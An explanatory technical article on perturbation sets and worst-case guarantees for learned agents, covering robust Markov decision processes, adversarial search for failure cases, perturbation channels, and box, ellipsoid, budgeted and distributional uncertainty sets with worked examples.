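# Perturbation sets and worst-case guarantees for learned agents: how they work and what they cost

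## What a perturbation set is and why a worst-case guarantee needs one

A perturbation set is an explicit list or region of the ways an agent's environment may differ from the one its designers planned for. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that operates a computer. The set lets designers make a limited promise that the agent will reach at least a stated level of performance in every environment in the set. Operations researchers, who developed much of the mathematics, call it an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set.

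Machine learning usually measures average performance, which is enough for many purposes but is a poor guide where one mistake can have severe consequences. In those settings even a very small probability of failure is too high, as Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argued in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). Another reason to consider worst cases is that they are often much easier to reason about than realistic ones, according to one contributor to the discussion of *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*.

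### Agents, policies and the nominal model

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of landing in each possible next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

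A policy, usually written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. It may draw on the whole history or, if it is a stationary policy, on the current state alone. The return is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The return depends on both the policy, which the designer chooses, and the transition probabilities P, which are outside the designer's control. In practice, the designer starts with a nominal model, which is the environment as estimated or designed, before any perturbation. The estimate might be the observed frequencies in a log of past transitions. Standard algorithms then find the best policy for the nominal model. But Grand-Clément points out that the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a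 policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under others quite close to them.

A delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes. The detour earns a certain reward of 6. The other route crosses two bridges and earns 10 if both crossings succeed and nothing otherwise. In the nominal model, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, so both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the bridge route has an expected reward of 8.1. (The trip is so short that we can ignore discounting.) A designer who trusts the nominal model sends the robot over the bridges. But 0.9 is only an estimate, and the designer may want a guarantee that still holds if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

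### Why a promise about every environment is empty

Suppose the designer wants a stronger guarantee, one that holds in any environment. We can treat this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the transition probabilities that hurt that policy most. An unrestricted adversary can choose transitions so that every action in every state yields r_min, the lowest reward in the problem, from the first step onwards. Every policy then earns r_min(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_min / (1 − γ). This is the lowest return possible in any environment, so no policy can have a stronger guarantee than that.

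In the robot's case, an unrestricted adversary collapses both bridges. It also floods the detour, since the "sure" 6 was only part of the nominal model. Crossing, taking the detour and staying in the garage all earn 0. The low figure is perhaps less of a problem than the fact that it is the same for every policy, so a designer can't use it to tell good policies from bad ones.

An adversary can defeat every navigation policy, including a perfect one, by adding a single wall to a maze. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on working out an expert's goals from its behaviour in several environments, includes an experiment on random mazes. In half of them, the generator keeps the first wall that cuts off every goal from the starting point, which leaves the maze unsolvable.

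The unrestricted guarantee fails even if we score the agent by its shortfall against the best policy for the same maze. Leonard Savage proposed a criterion of this kind, minimax regret, in 1951. It stops unsolvable mazes from counting against the agent, because the shortfall is zero when no policy can succeed. But an adversary that can build any world can build one with two doors, one leading to a permanent reward and the other to a pit with no way out, and nothing to show which is which. In at least one of the two possible worlds, the agent picks the right door with probability at most one half, so it loses at least half of the available reward. With a hundred doors, only one of which leads to the reward, it loses at least 99% in some world.

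A useful guarantee therefore has to exclude some possibilities, and the perturbation set specifies which ones. For the robot, the designer might leave the detour unchanged and let each crossing's success probability lie anywhere from 0.9 − e to 0.9 + e, with the upper limit capped at 1. The radius e is how far the set extends from the nominal model. At e = 0 the set contains only the nominal model, and whether the robot should still cross depends on how large e is. The two bridges' probabilities can vary independently, which makes the set rectangular and matters a good deal for computation.

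### The max-min problem

Given a perturbation set U, the designer's problem is

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A policy's worst-case return is the least it earns in any environment in U. The robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. If that return is L, the policy earns at least L in every environment in the set, and no policy guarantees more. Grand-Clément shows that an optimal policy always exists when states and actions are finite and rewards are discounted. A worst environment for a given policy also exists, provided that the set includes its boundary.

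The order of the two choices matters. Saying that every environment has some good policy is a much weaker guarantee, because the agent would have to know which environment it was in. A small example, adapted from Grand-Clément, shows the difference. A machine has two levers, and U contains two possible wirings. Under wiring A, the left lever leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the right lever leads to a room with no reward. Under wiring B, the levers are swapped. From either room, the agent returns to the levers. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knows the wiring reaches the reward every time and collects 4.74. If the agent doesn't know the wiring and must apply the same rule at every visit, always pulling the left lever guarantees nothing, because the wiring may be B. The best it can guarantee is 2.37, by tossing a fair coin each time.

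Memory helps because the agent can toss the coin once, see which room it ends up in, and from then on repeat its choice or switch. That guarantees 4.29, most of what it would get with full knowledge. But this gain assumes that Nature picks the wiring once, before the first move. If Nature could rewire the machine between visits, memory would not help and the guarantee would drop back to 2.37. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) calls the case with one fixed choice "static" and the case where the environment may keep changing "dynamic", and argues that the two are equivalent under mild hypotheses. The lever example shows that some hypothesis is needed. A full description of a perturbation set therefore covers when the environment may change as well as how far.

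### From Wald's rule to adversarial examples

The max-min idea is older than any learned agent. In work published between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that a person facing severe uncertainty should choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. His rule requires a list of the possible states of the world but no probabilities for them. In 1973 Allen Soyster applied the idea to linear programming, the optimisation of a linear objective under linear constraints, by requiring solutions to satisfy the constraints for every value the uncertain coefficients might take. In effect his method assumed that every coefficient takes its worst value at once, so its plans were very cautious. In papers of 1998 and 1999, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski studied other shapes of set, notably ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where all the coefficients take their worst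 values together. They showed that many of the resulting problems are still practical to solve. The performance that such caution gives up in ordinary conditions, called the price of robustness, became a research topic in its own right.

Robust MDPs apply the same reasoning to sequences of decisions, and Grand-Clément dates the field's active period from the mid-2000s. Machine learning came to perturbation sets separately, after researchers in the 2010s found that image classifiers with excellent average accuracy could fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, carefully calculated changes. Kohli and colleagues give the example of a sloth image that a classifier labels a race car with more than 99% confidence, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation set in such work is typically all images within some small distance of the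 original. Searching this set for failures turned out to be far easier than proving that it contained none. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, states that researchers should verify models but so far only know how to test them.

### Guarantees, certificates and attacks

In Seshia's slides on verified AI, the verification question is whether system S, running in environment E, satisfies specification φ. The answer is either yes, with a proof, or no, with a counterexample. For a learned agent, S is the policy, E ranges over the perturbation set, and φ might be "the return is at least 5".

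The perturbation set describes the world, and it can be wrong because the real environment may lie outside it. The guarantee is only that this policy earns at least L if the real environment is in the set. A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance over the whole set, which justifies asserting the guarantee. Even a valid certificate is of little use if the set leaves out the environment the agent meets. A guarantee can also be true even if nobody has certified it. Kohli and colleagues describe their verification method as sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it fails to prove some things that are true.

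An attack works from the other side. The attacker searches the set for an environment P′ in which the policy does badly. Since the worst case is at least as bad as any particular case, the return in P′ is an upper bound on the worst-case return. Together with a certificate L, it brackets the truth:

L ≤ min over P in U of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P′)

An agent at the two levers pulls the left one 70% of the time. Its worst-case return is 1.42, under wiring B. An attacker who tries only wiring A measures a return of 3.32, which is an upper bound on the worst case. A simple certificate gives a lower bound of 0, because no reward in the problem is negative. Both bounds are correct, but they are too loose to be much use.

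A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Kwiatkowska, in slides from 2018, distinguishes verification, which rules out adversarial examples over a stated region and set of manipulations, from falsification, which searches for them and gives no guarantee if it finds none. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. An attacker also usually estimates the return from a finite number of trials, so the upper bound has some statistical error. An attack on one policy does not give an upper bound on the max-min value, because another policy may do better in the same environment. An upper bound on what any policy could guarantee requires the best possible return in some single member of the set.

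### A search for mazes that defeat good navigators

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, a workshop paper by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues presented in May 2019, is an early example of worst-case analysis applied to agents rather than image classifiers. The agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, which they saw from a first-person view. A program generated the mazes, and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) had recently matched human performance on average. Ruderman and colleagues left the agents unchanged and optimised the structure of the maze to make them fail.

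The search found mazes in which the agents never reached the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. According to Kohli and colleagues' account of the work, most maps had a low probability of failure and a small fraction had one near 1. Random sampling almost never produced the bad maps, which is why average scores had not revealed them. The agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, so complexity was not the cause. Failures also transferred between agents, even those with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the cause was something the agents had in common, perhaps the range of mazes they had trained on, rather than a quirk of one network.

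If mazes arrive at random from the same generator, the agents are about as good as their averages suggest, so these results should not be read as a failure rate. They matter when the maze comes from another source, such as an opponent or a building that the generator's designers didn't think to include. The low worst case here also differs from the one in the unrestricted game, where no policy could have done better. A competent navigator can solve a simple maze with a reachable goal, so the fault here lies with the agent. A sensible perturbation set for navigation would therefore include such mazes and leave out the unsolvable ones.

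Other work from the same period made the search faster and more general. Kohli and colleagues describe two methods for finding failures of reinforcement-learning agents. One directly minimises the agent's expected reward, and the other learns from experience to predict which situations are likely to cause failure. They say these methods found failures in minutes that would have taken days to find by random testing, or that testers would have missed altogether. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model of the environment and used it to produce worlds that pushed agents' reward well below or well above the average that researchers usually report.

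More recent work looks for what the bad environments have in common. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes the weaknesses of particular navigation agents in terms of measurable features of a house. For DD-PPO, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the success rate differed by 28.5 points depending on how much of the target room has a view of the target. For Uni-NaVid, which builds on a vision-language model, the largest difference was 37.3 points, depending on what fraction of the shortest path the agent has to cover before the target first comes into sight. These are differences between averages over groups of episodes, so they don't bound the worst case in either direction, but they suggest which features of a house an attacker should try to change first.

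## Choosing which parts of the environment may vary

In the bridge example, only the crossing probabilities could differ from the nominal model, but real hazards take several forms. Fog degrades what a camera records, a worn gear changes how a motor carries out a command, and ice changes where a car goes even when its wheels turn as commanded. Each of these changes enters the loop between agent and environment at a different place, called a channel. A designer has to choose a channel before setting the size of a perturbation set, because a policy that is robust to changes in one channel may fail under changes in another.

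### Six channels

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which disruptions can enter through the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. Dividing the environment into its parts gives six channels.

| Channel | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | In state s, the agent sees ν(s), a member of a set B(s) of states near s | A GPS reading is several metres off |
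| Executed actions | The agent chooses a, but the environment receives a′ | A motor delivers less thrust than commanded |
| Transition dynamics | The transition probabilities P range over a set around the nominal ones | The payload is heavier than planned |
| Rewards | The reward function r ranges over a set | The price of electricity changes |
| Starting conditions | The distribution p₀ of the first state ranges over a set | The robot starts up facing a wall |
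| Other agents | Another agent's policy σ ranges over a set, and transitions depend on both agents' actions | A second robot arm gets in the way |

Transition dynamics are the usual subject of robust MDPs, and this channel can absorb some of the others. An agent that sees the true state feels a faulty motor or a hostile neighbour only through the rewards it gets and the state it lands in next. If the other agent follows a fixed policy σ, for example, the transition probabilities become

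P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

so a set of policies for the other agent is also a set of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément notes that the first paper on robust MDPs, by Satia and Lave in 1973, already saw the connection with two-player stochastic games. The price is that the worst case treats every other agent as an enemy. That suits one of the tasks in *Robust Gymnasium*, in which a second robot arm tries to stop the first from succeeding. It suits pedestrians badly, unless the designer limits the set to things that pedestrians plausibly do.

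Observation errors can't be absorbed in this way, because a robust MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state.

Whether to let rewards vary is more disputed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, excludes them because an agent uses its reward function only during training. That is true of a finished policy, whose behaviour doesn't depend on later changes in the reward. But a designer who is choosing a policy may be unsure what its results will be worth, and a set of reward functions describes that uncertainty. Such a set is also comparatively easy to handle, because the policy and the transition probabilities determine how often each state and action occur, and the rewards only weight those frequencies. Grand-Clément shows that a linear program finds the best policy for a finite list of possible reward functions, even if the set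 isn't rectangular. If the transitions vary too and the reward depends on the next state, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time.

Starting conditions seem to be the simplest part of the environment to vary. The expected return is a weighted average of the returns from each possible first state, so if the starting distribution can vary freely, the worst one puts all its weight on the state with the lowest return. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state, so changing the starting distribution changes the guaranteed return but not the choice of policy. When observations are perturbed, no single policy is guaranteed to be best from every state.

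### When the agent sees the wrong state

A car that relies on a slightly wrong GPS position can plan a route that would be safe from that position and still hit a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP to describe such cases in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, the environment is in a state s, and the adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) from the permitted set B(s). For the car, B(s) might contain every position within the GPS receiver's stated error. The agent picks an action as if ν(s) were the true state, but the environment's next state depends on that action and s.

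Engineers often model imperfect sensors with a partially observable MDP, which gives each possible reading a known probability. The state-adversarial model instead uses the most harmful reading in B(s), without assigning probabilities.

For a fixed policy, the most harmful readings are fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the states it can display and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Choosing the policy is harder, which they illustrate in their appendix with three rooms arranged in a ring. At each step the agent either stays or moves to the next room. It earns 1 for leaving room 1, and 1 for staying in room 2 or room 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The adversary can display any room number to the agent.

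The best nominal policy is to leave room 1 and stay in the other two, which earns 100 from any room if the display is accurate. But if an adversary displays "2" in room 1 and "1" in the other rooms, every action is wrong and the return falls to 0. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or leave earns 50 from every room, whatever the adversary does. An agent that always stays earns 100 from rooms 2 and 3 and 0 from room 1.

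No stationary policy is best from all three rooms. To guarantee 100 from room 2, the agent must stay whatever the display shows, because the adversary could show it any reading that sometimes made it leave. But an agent that always stays gets 0 from room 1, where flipping a coin would guarantee 50. The designer has to accept a worse result from one starting room to get a better one from another. Specifying a starting distribution resolves this by giving the designer a single number to maximise, so a perturbation set for observations is incomplete without a starting distribution.

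The coin-tosser is safe because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it sees. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. The loss from perturbed observations is at most C × D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities (in total variation, the biggest difference in the probability of any set of actions) when the true state is replaced by a permitted false one. The constant is

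C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |r|

In the three rooms, C is 19,802 and no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 0.005. The bound is more useful as a reason to train policies that respond smoothly to their inputs than as a certificate.

### When the agent's action is not the one carried out

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposed two models in which an adversary interferes with the agent's actions, each with a radius α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic model, the environment receives the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α. In the noisy model, it always receives the blend (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's. The paper compares the probabilistic model to someone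 suddenly pushing a robot, and the noisy model to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

The best behaviour can differ between the models. Suppose a drone is heading straight for a lamp post and has one moment to swerve. Its sideways thrust ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), either direction avoids the post, and the reward is the square of the executed thrust. With α = 0.2 in the probabilistic model, the drone can go full right. It earns 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise the adversary substitutes zero thrust, so the guaranteed expected reward is 0.8. In the noisy model, the adversary counters full right with full left, which reduces the thrust to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the reward to 0.36. If the drone instead chooses full left or full right at random with equal probability, the adversary can't predict which direction will oppose it, and the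 guaranteed expected reward rises to 0.64.

This is an instance of a general result by Tessler and colleagues, who prove that the probabilistic model always has a deterministic best policy, while the agent may need to randomise in the noisy model. In the probabilistic model, either the agent's action or the adversary's takes effect at each step, so the agent doesn't need to guess what the adversary is about to do.

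Tessler and colleagues also show that the probabilistic model is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular set. The designer chooses a single number, α, which determines the set. This is convenient because it is often unclear where a set of transition probabilities should come from. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this set is closely related to sets defined by total variation distance. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't represent every kind of worst case. The adversary can choose only from the agent's own actions, so the set doesn't include a force stronger than the agent's motors.

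Researchers sometimes use action perturbations as a stand-in for dynamics they haven't modelled, even though the real disturbance may not come from the actions, as *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) observes. There is some evidence that this helps. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against an action adversary and then changed the robots' mass. Both models did better than ordinary training in most of the tasks, although the probabilistic one did worse at balancing a pole, perhaps because its adversary was too strong for the task to be learnable. But these are average scores on the masses tested, so they don't extend a guarantee for perturbed actions to changed masses.

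### What the adversary knows and when it moves

A guarantee depends on whether the adversary chooses once or repeatedly and on what it knows when it chooses.

A perturbation that is chosen once and then stays fixed represents facts that the designer doesn't know but that don't change during the task, such as the weight of a parcel, the friction of a floor or the calibration error of a sensor. G. N. Iyengar's 2005 paper on robust dynamic programming, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, gives this as the original motivation, with true transition probabilities that are fixed but that the designer can only estimate to within a set. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a disruption can also change between episodes while staying fixed within each one, as a parcel's weight does from one delivery to the next.

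Gusts of wind and interference on a radio link call for a new choice at each step. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases by what the adversary has seen when it chooses:

- It chooses before the current state is known. This is the most natural model of weather, which doesn't look where the drone is.
- It sees the current state but not the agent's action, like a goalkeeper who has to dive as the striker kicks.
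- It sees both the state and the action, like an intruder who reads each command on the control link before altering it.

Extra information can make the adversary much stronger. At the lamp post, an adversary that saw the result of the coin toss would lower the drone's guarantee from 0.64 back to 0.36. Seeing the state can also make a restriction on the set ineffective. If the set contains only winds that blow in the same direction over the whole city, an adversary that chooses after seeing the drone's position can still use a north wind in one street and a south wind in the next. Grand-Clément proves that when the adversary chooses after seeing the state, a set of transition probabilities is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

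Even an adversary that commits before seeing the state can gain from changing its choice from step to step. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a balloon with no controls drifts between two fields and earns 1 for each step that it stays over the same field. One wind carries it to field A from either field, another carries it to field B, and the perturbation set contains both winds and every mixture of them. By alternating the two winds, the adversary moves the balloon at every step and keeps the balloon's return at 0. With γ = 0.9, any fixed choice gives the balloon a return of about 5 or more, out of a possible 10.

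The most general adversary can base its choices on the whole history. It can represent an attacker who studies the agent's habits, another driver who reacts to how the agent has been driving, or wear and tear, although wear that the agent causes by its own actions raises further problems. Iyengar showed that history gives the adversary no extra power if the perturbation set is rectangular (the adversary chooses separately for each state and action) and the agent follows a stationary policy. The worst response is then a fixed choice, so the designer doesn't need to specify when the adversary chooses. The timing matters again when the agent has memory, because it can then learn a fixed disturbance.

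A designer who is unsure whether a change will stay fixed can assume that the environment may change at every step. The worst-case return under this assumption is never higher than for a fixed change, so the guarantee remains valid, though it may be much too cautious.

### Wind on a delivery drone

A delivery drone starts on the centre line of a narrow street and should stay on it as it flies. Walls stand 1.2 metres to either side of the line. Once a second, the drone measures its sideways distance x from the line, and its policy is to steer back by that distance, up to a limit of 2 metres per correction. In still air, the drone moves exactly as commanded. The designer is worried about wind and could model it in any of three channels.

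As an observation perturbation, the wind shakes the drone and makes its position reading wrong by some amount d of up to 1 metre. As an action perturbation, it enters through the noisy model with α = 0.2. As a dynamics perturbation, it pushes the drone sideways by a distance w of up to 1.5 metres each second. The distance after one second is then:

- observation: x′ = x − (x + d) = −d, which is never more than 1 metre
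- action: x′ = x − 0.8x + 0.2b, with b between −2 and 2, which is never more than 0.5 metres
- dynamics: x′ = x − x + w = w, which can reach 1.5 metres

All three results are correct. Under both the observation and action models, the drone stays clear of the walls, so a designer who relied on either would let it fly. If the real wind pushes it by 1.5 metres a second, it hits a wall within the first second. The observation guarantee covers bad readings in still air, and the action guarantee covers a disturbance with a fifth of the drone's steering power. Only the dynamics guarantee covers a force of a given strength. It also shows that a better policy wouldn't solve the problem, since the drone can't know which way the first gust will blow.

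A larger radius wouldn't fix the other two models. To give the adversary a push of 1.5 metres in the action model, the designer would have to set α to 0.75. This would also take away three quarters of the drone's steering, which wind doesn't do, and no policy could then keep the drone on the line. The observation model is worse, because nothing in it ever pushes the drone off the line. Its most robust policy is never to steer, which keeps the drone at exactly zero however bad the readings get but would let it drift away in a real wind.

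How often the wind may change also matters. Suppose the designer adds memory, so that the drone works out the last second's wind from its unexplained movement and leans against it. In a steady wind of 1.5 metres a second, the drone is blown out to 1.5 metres, returns to the line within three more seconds and stays there. But if the wind can change every second, the worst case is a reversal just when the drone is leaning fully against it. The lean and the gust then push the same way, and the drone is thrown 3 metres to the other side, twice as far as it ever strays under the simpler policy.

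### From a hazard list to a channel

The drone suggests a procedure:

1. Describe each hazard as a physical event with a size that someone can measure, such as a gust of a certain speed.
2. Ask what the hazard would do to an agent that sent no commands. If the world would carry on as normal and only the readings would be wrong, the channel is observations. If the hazard works by distorting commands, the channel is actions. If the world would change anyway, the channel is dynamics, or other agents if the source makes decisions of its own. A hazard that is over before the first decision belongs in the starting conditions, and one that only changes what outcomes are worth belongs in the rewards.
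3. Ask how long the hazard keeps the same value and what its source can observe, and give the adversary that much information and no more.
4. If a hazard uses two channels, perturb both at once.

The last step is easy to skip, but separate guarantees don't cover simultaneous disturbances, because each assumes that the other channel is undisturbed. If the reading is off by 1 metre and the wind pushes the drone 1.5 metres, the drone can stray 2.5 metres from the line. Gu and colleagues found that existing algorithms often did poorly on difficult tasks with only one channel disturbed, so joint perturbation is a demanding test.

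Several symptoms suggest that the designer chose wrongly. If a robust policy ignores a working sensor, like the drone that never steers, the designer may have modeled a physical force as an observation error. If the worst case is something that no hazard on the list could produce, such as a parcel whose weight changes every second, the channel may be right but the timing wrong. If the set covers past failures only when its radius is implausibly large, those failures probably came through another channel.

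An agent tested only against perturbed actions may look robust just because those are the easiest perturbations to withstand. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports that all the agents it covers, with or without robust training, withstood disturbed actions to some extent, and that disturbed dynamics and observations did more damage.

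## Setting the shape and size of the set

Once the designer of the delivery robot has decided that only the two crossing probabilities may vary, each by up to 0.2 from its nominal value of 0.9, there is still the question of which combinations of changes to allow. Write the success probability of bridge i as 0.9 + 0.2zᵢ, so that zᵢ = −1 is the worst value for that bridge. Robust optimisation offers three common shapes for the set of allowed pairs (z₁, z₂):

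- A box allows every pair with −1 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1. Both bridges can drop to 0.7 together, so crossing guarantees 10 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9.
- An ellipsoid requires z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. In the worst case both bridges drop to about 0.76, and crossing guarantees 5.75.
- A budgeted set keeps the limits of the box and adds |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1, so only one bridge can go all the way to 0.7. Crossing guarantees 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6.3.

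The detour earns 6, so the robot should cross if the set is budgeted and take the detour if it is either of the other two. The largest change to any one bridge is the same in all three sets, so the difference in the decision comes only from their shape. A box suits hazards with a common cause, such as a flood that affects both bridges. Choosing either of the other two shapes means judging that the parameters are unlikely to reach their worst values together.

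Only the box is rectangular. Grand-Clément lists a budgeted set for MDPs, with the name "lightning does not strike twice", among the non-rectangular ones.

### From an uncertain constraint to a solvable problem

These shapes became popular because they keep optimisation problems solvable. Take an agent that loads parcels into a van with a weight limit b. Let xᵢ be 1 if it loads parcel i and 0 if not. The parcel's weight is āᵢ + dᵢzᵢ, where āᵢ is the nominal weight and dᵢ the largest possible error. The van must stay within its limit for every z in the perturbation set Z:

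Σ āᵢxᵢ + max over z in Z of [ Σ dᵢxᵢzᵢ ] ≤ b

The second term is a safety margin. With a box, every parcel is as heavy as possible in the worst case, and the margin is Σ dᵢxᵢ. This is linear in x, so a linear program stays linear. With an ellipsoid Σ zᵢ² ≤ Ω², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a margin of Ω √(Σ dᵢ²xᵢ²), and the problem becomes a second-order cone program. Standard solvers also handle these well, but whole-number choices such as "load or don't load" tend to slow them down more than in the linear case.

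The budgeted set takes one more step. Its condition is that every zᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and that Σ |zᵢ| ≤ Γ, where Γ (gamma) is the budget. If Γ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of dᵢxᵢ. That isn't linear, because which values are largest depends on what the agent loads. Linear-programming duality gets round the difficulty. Negative errors only make the van lighter, so the adversary's problem is

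maximise Σ dᵢxᵢzᵢ subject to 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ zᵢ ≤ Γ

Attach a price t ≥ 0 to the budget and a price pᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit zᵢ ≤ 1, and choose them so that t + pᵢ ≥ dᵢxᵢ for every parcel. Then for any z that the adversary can pick,

Σ dᵢxᵢzᵢ ≤ Σ (t + pᵢ)zᵢ ≤ Γt + Σ pᵢ

So any such prices give an upper bound on the margin. The best prices give it exactly: set t to the Γ-th largest value of dᵢxᵢ and pᵢ to the amount by which dᵢxᵢ exceeds t, and the right-hand side adds up to the Γ largest values. The robust constraint is therefore equivalent to

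Σ āᵢxᵢ + Γt + Σ pᵢ ≤ b, with t + pᵢ ≥ dᵢxᵢ, t ≥ 0 and pᵢ ≥ 0

The solver doesn't have to find the best prices separately. If some prices satisfy the first inequality, the true margin satisfies it too, because it is no larger than the margin those prices give. For n parcels, this adds n + 1 variables and n constraints, all linear.

### What a budget buys

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budget in *The Price of Robustness*, a paper of 2004. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting Γ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's fully cautious one. If at most Γ coefficients deviate, the constraint certainly holds. If more of them do, it will probably still hold. Bertsimas and Sim proved that when the n errors are independent and symmetric around zero,

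Pr(constraint violated) ≤ exp(−Γ²/(2n))

Suppose the van carries 100 parcels, each with a nominal weight of 10 kg and an error of up to 2 kg. The box requires a margin of 200 kg. A budget of 30 requires 60 kg, and by the bound, the chance of overloading is at most e^(−4.5), about 1.1%. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 gives the same margin and the same bound. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin needed for a given level of risk grows with the square root of the number of parcels, while the box's margin grows in proportion to the number of parcels.

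This reasoning assumes that the errors in the parcels' weights are independent. If the depot's scale reads 1 kg too low, each of the 100 parcels is still within its 2 kg tolerance, but the van is 100 kg heavier than planned, which exceeds the 60 kg margin.

In their knapsack experiment, Bertsimas and Sim chose among 200 items whose weights could be off by 10%. The nominal solution had a value of 5,592. Full protection lowered this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ = 36.8, the loss was 1.54%, less than a third of the loss under full protection, and the chance of exceeding the capacity was at most 0.57% according to a sharper version of their bound.

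A fixed budget helps less when a solution uses few of the uncertain coefficients. If the depot offers 200 parcels but the van has room for only 30, the exponential bound gives Γ ≈ 43 for a 1% risk. That exceeds the number of parcels on board, so the agent is back to full protection. In 2013, Michael Poss proposed letting the budget depend on the solution. For a load of 30 parcels, the same bound then gives a budget of only about 17. In tests on knapsack problems, his variable budget reduced the price of robustness by 18% on average.

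### Balls of probability distributions

A bridge crossing has two outcomes, so one number describes it. Most transitions in an MDP have more, and the set then has to contain whole probability distributions. The usual choice is a ball, which contains every distribution p whose distance from the nominal distribution p̄ is at most the radius. Four ways of measuring the distance are common:

- total variation: ½ Σ |p(s) − p̄(s)|
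- chi-square divergence: Σ (p(s) − p̄(s))² / p̄(s)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p(s) log(p(s)/p̄(s))
- Wasserstein distance: the smallest possible value of Σ m(s, s′) × dist(s, s′), where m(s, s′) is the amount of probability moved from s to s′ in order to turn p̄ into p

Distances aren't comparable between measures. When a bridge's success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the change is 0.1 in total variation, 0.11 in chi-square divergence and 0.044 in KL divergence.

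The balls also differ in what they let the adversary do. Suppose a drone lands on its pad, worth 10, with nominal probability 0.9, and on a lawn 5 metres away, worth 6, with probability 0.1. A pond 45 metres beyond the lawn is worth 0 and has nominal probability 0. The nominal expected value is 9.6. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of the probability from the pad to the pond, which lowers the value to 8.6. A chi-square ball of radius 0.11 lets the adversary move the same amount from the pad, but only to the lawn, which lowers the value to 9.2. The KL and chi-square divergences both become infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that p̄ rules out, so the adversary can't move probability to the pond at any radius. In a Wasserstein ball, moving probability farther uses up more of the radius. At a radius of 0.5 metres, the worst value is again 9.2, and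 the probability of landing in the pond is at most 1.1%.

A designer who estimates p̄ from a log should be wary of the two divergences, because if the log happens to contain no landing in the pond, the estimated probability of one is zero. It stays zero for every distribution in the ball, however large the ball is.

Finding the worst distribution seems to require a search over every possible way of spreading probability across the next states. Duality again makes it much easier. Let V(s) be the value of landing in s. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for the total-variation ball of radius σ that involves a single unknown number α:

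worst value = max over α of [ E min(V, α) − σ(α − min V) ]

The expectation is under the nominal distribution, and α lies between the lowest and highest values of V. For the drone the best choice is α = 10, which gives 9.6 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.6, as before. For a chi-square ball, the penalty becomes the square root of σ times the variance of min(V, α). Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the version for a KL ball of radius δ:

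worst value = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log E exp(−V/λ) − λδ ]

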